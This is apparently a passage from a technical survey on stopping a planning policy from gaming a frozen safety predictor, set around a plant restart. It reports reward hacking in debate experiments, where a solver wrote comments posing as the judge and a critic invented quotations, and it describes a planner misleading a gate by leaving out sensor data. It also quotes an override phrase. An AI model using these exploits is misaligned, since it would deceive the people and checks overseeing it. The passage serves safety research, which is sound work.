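Treating the planner's text as a communication act keeps some of that information. Suppose the planner writes that the night crew inspected the seals. If it would write this in 95% of cases where the crew had done so and in 80% of cases where it had not, the claim should raise the odds of an inspection by only 19%. But a frozen predictor doesn't have these rates, and they change as the planner trains.

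The paper sets out requirements for the labelling but includes no finished algorithm or experiments. Its proposal requires a predictor trained from scratch on labelled data. The paper therefore gives little reason to expect that a label in an ordinary language model's prompt would have the same effect.

### A critic that also chooses inputs

In a debate, the planner still chooses inputs, but an opponent chooses some as well. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this on hard mathematics problems. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a frozen and weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite:

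1. The model, acting as the solver, writes a solution.
2. The same model, acting as the critic, writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver earns the share of votes in its favour, and the critic earns the rest.

In the comparison run, the judge read only the solution. The solver's reward rose, while its accuracy on held-out problems rose and then fell. The solver learned to write comments as if it were the judge. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of its answers used this trick. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

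With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a solver trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between them. The stable accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without the true answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

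The critic can fool the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. With this weaker judge, a rebuttal from the solver nearly restored the accuracy reached with the normal judge. Training was also slower, because it used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver.

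At the plant, the critic would earn reward when the predicted risk rose, so it would look for evidence the planner left out. A strict limit on how much evidence each side may submit could still mislead the predictor. If the archive holds seven reports in the seal's favour and three against, the full set gives odds of 16 to 1 in its favour, or 94%. If each side may submit only three reports, they cancel out and the predictor returns 50%. Each side should therefore be free to submit every relevant document, word for word, though neither can submit a reading that nobody took.

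Mathematics may also be an unusually favourable subject, because a critic can point to a definite mistake. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to detect where correctness is ambiguous. They also found that a critic was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth when rewarded for doing so, and that finding faults in a solution was easier.

### Penalising uncertain predictions

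The planner can also choose unusual actions for which the predictor has little data. In model-based reinforcement learning, where a policy trains against a world model, the standard defence is pessimism. It replaces the predicted reward $r(s,a)$ for action $a$ in situation $s$ with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ is the estimated uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

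One way to estimate $u$ is to train several models on the same data from different random starting weights and measure how much their predictions differ. A safety gate would add the penalty to the predicted risk. Suppose three predictors return 3.8%, 4.0% and 4.2% for a familiar restart and 1%, 4% and 7% for an unusual one. Both sets average 4%, but their standard deviations are 0.16 and 2.4 percentage points. With $\lambda = 1$, the gate would use about 4.2% for the first restart and 6.4% for the second, and block the second.

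MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, made the approach well known for offline learning, in which a policy learns only from recorded data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how MOPO subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward, while MOReL builds a pessimistic world model that discourages leaving known situations. MOReL marks situations where its models disagree as a "HALT" region and gives a very large penalty for entering it. *UNIQ* (2026) points out that the scale of the disagreement depends on the task, so a penalty tuned for one plant may be wrong for another.

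Recent tests support the idea that disagreement among an ensemble's members marks unfamiliar inputs. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an ensemble on a simulated hopping robot with varying friction. Disagreement fell by a factor of 7 to 8 on the kinds of task in the training data. On other tasks it stayed high, ending at about 28 times the level for familiar tasks.

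Yu and colleagues tested a penalty on language models, using a different estimate of uncertainty. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical GSM8K answers, and used its prediction error as $u$. The table gives the percentage of selected answers that were correct, at the best number of candidates and at 512 candidates.

| Test | Selected by | Best accuracy | Accuracy at 512 |
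|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 |
| | Reward model with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| | Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | Reward model | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| | Reward model with penalty | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| | Penalty alone | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reward model | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| | Reward model with penalty | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| | Penalty alone | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and about half of it on BIG-Bench Hard. But on the two tests outside the network's training data, choosing the most typical answer worked better than combining typicality with the reward model's scores. Those scores apparently did more harm than good there, so the results show that caution helps when the predictor is poor, but they don't show that it makes the predictor's scores reliable.

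Pessimism also has drawbacks. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered actions even if they are good, so it might never try a safer way of restarting the plant. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the uncertainty estimate can be wrong far from the data. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that more cautious offline training, which kept a reasoning model closer to its starting behaviour, made it exploit its reward model more in later training.

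Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the models share, because the error shifts every answer equally, as Afrin and Shihab showed for judges. If none of the training data covers slow-acting solvent leaks, every model may return 1% and the penalty will be close to zero. The same happens if the planner leaves the faulty sensor out of an otherwise ordinary query. A planner trained against the penalised estimate would have an incentive to find such cases, since they give a low estimate with little or no penalty.

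### Learning from real outcomes

Real outcomes can expose a shared error. WM-PPO, by Gao and colleagues, trains its world model on each round's new steps, including those from failed episodes, so the training data reflect the current policy. But the predictor is then no longer fixed. After each update, an engineer cannot assume that the neutral question about the restart still returns 7%, and has to repeat the earlier tests.

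Some designs keep the weights fixed and give the model the outcomes as input. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a frozen language model reads records of real experiments and predicts the results of proposed ones. The system runs a few of the proposals with the highest predictions and adds their results to the records. Testing these proposals is a good choice because the highest predictions are the most likely to be too high. Deleting the records restores the original predictor, but the records are also an input that the policy influences through its proposals.

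The same paper describes a method called WMRL, which does not change the frozen model's input but rescales its predictions to fit real results. At the plant, this might turn every estimate of 4% into 5%. It would correct an average bias, but it would adjust a 4% estimate in the same way whether or not the policy had steered the model into producing it.

Developers could also update the predictor in separate versions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* allows later outcomes to be used only as ordinary records in a larger dataset for a new training run. The plant would keep one frozen predictor in use, train its successor on the accumulated records, and test the successor on the reference queries before making the switch. A blind spot in the predictor would last until the next version.

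### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The designs so far assume that the predictor has no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes how to train such a predictor to match the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for a fixed dataset. Developers may train it to forecast the consequences of its own answers, but they may never reward or select it because of those consequences. This rules out even choosing between saved versions by how well each one worked in use.

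The paper calls this consequence-invariant training and defines it through relabelling. Let $\sigma$ swap possible futures without changing the past or any prior probability, for example by exchanging heads and tails for a future toss of a fair coin. Write $\sigma Q$ for the predictor $Q$ with the futures in its questions swapped in the same way, and $T(Q \to Q')$ for the probability that one training step turns $Q$ into $Q'$. Training is consequence-invariant when the swap makes no difference to these probabilities:

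$$T(Q \to Q') = T(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q').$$

Training that favoured predictors whose answers led to heads would break this rule, because it would treat the two sides differently. The rule gives no protection where the futures lack this symmetry, and the paper acknowledges that the rule is hard to test from a predictor's behaviour.

The paper calls a predictor dangerous if using it would raise the log-odds of harm over the whole deployment by more than a chosen limit, even with the guardrail withholding the predictor's riskiest answers.

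The safety theorem sorts predictors into bands $B$ with similar training loss. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let $C$ be the most that training can multiply that share within a band. Then at every training step

$$P(\text{dangerous}) = \sum_B P(\text{dangerous} \mid B)\,P(B) \;\le\; \sum_B C R\,P(B) = CR.$$

The theorem assumes that a finite $C$ exists and that training never reaches a kind of predictor that was impossible at the start. The proof is simple algebra, so the conclusion is only as strong as the case that $C$ and $R$ are small. For $R$, the paper gives the example of a mental-health chatbot that could do severe harm only if the predictor wrongly cleared 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each mistake and the mistakes were independent, a fraction $10^{-20000}$ of predictors would make all 10,000. The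 paper assumes independence only for illustration, and nobody can yet compute $C$ or $R$ for a real system. A search that found many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that $R$ is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

The safety case also depends on the assumption that a perfect Bayesian predictor behind the guardrail would be safe over the whole deployment. But the guardrail checks one answer at a time, so small increases in risk can add up. Suppose each of 50 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.1, which the guardrail allows. If the increases add, a risk of 0.1% becomes about 13%.

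### Honest but possible to mislead

Consequence-invariant training is meant to produce a predictor that doesn't try to mislead anyone. The theorem doesn't cover whether a planner can mislead the predictor through its choice of inputs, the way someone can keep a smoke alarm silent by covering it with a plastic bag.

If the theorem were applied to the plant anyway, its bound could be uninformative, because whether a predictor counts as dangerous depends on how people and other systems use it. If the users are ordinary engineers, scattered mistakes do little harm, and only a rare, coordinated pattern of mistakes counts as dangerous. But if a planner searches for the mistakes and builds its plans around them, almost any imperfect predictor could lead to serious harm. $R$ would then be close to one, and the bound would still be true but guarantee nothing.

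The paper does give reasons to expect some resistance. A predictor that treats "ignore previous instructions" as something a source wrote has no reason to obey it, and a false record competes with other explanations of the same data. The paper leaves the extent of this protection to future work. It would do little against a planner that makes no false claims but leaves out the sensor reading, so the gate would still need a form that software fills in from the plant's own instruments.
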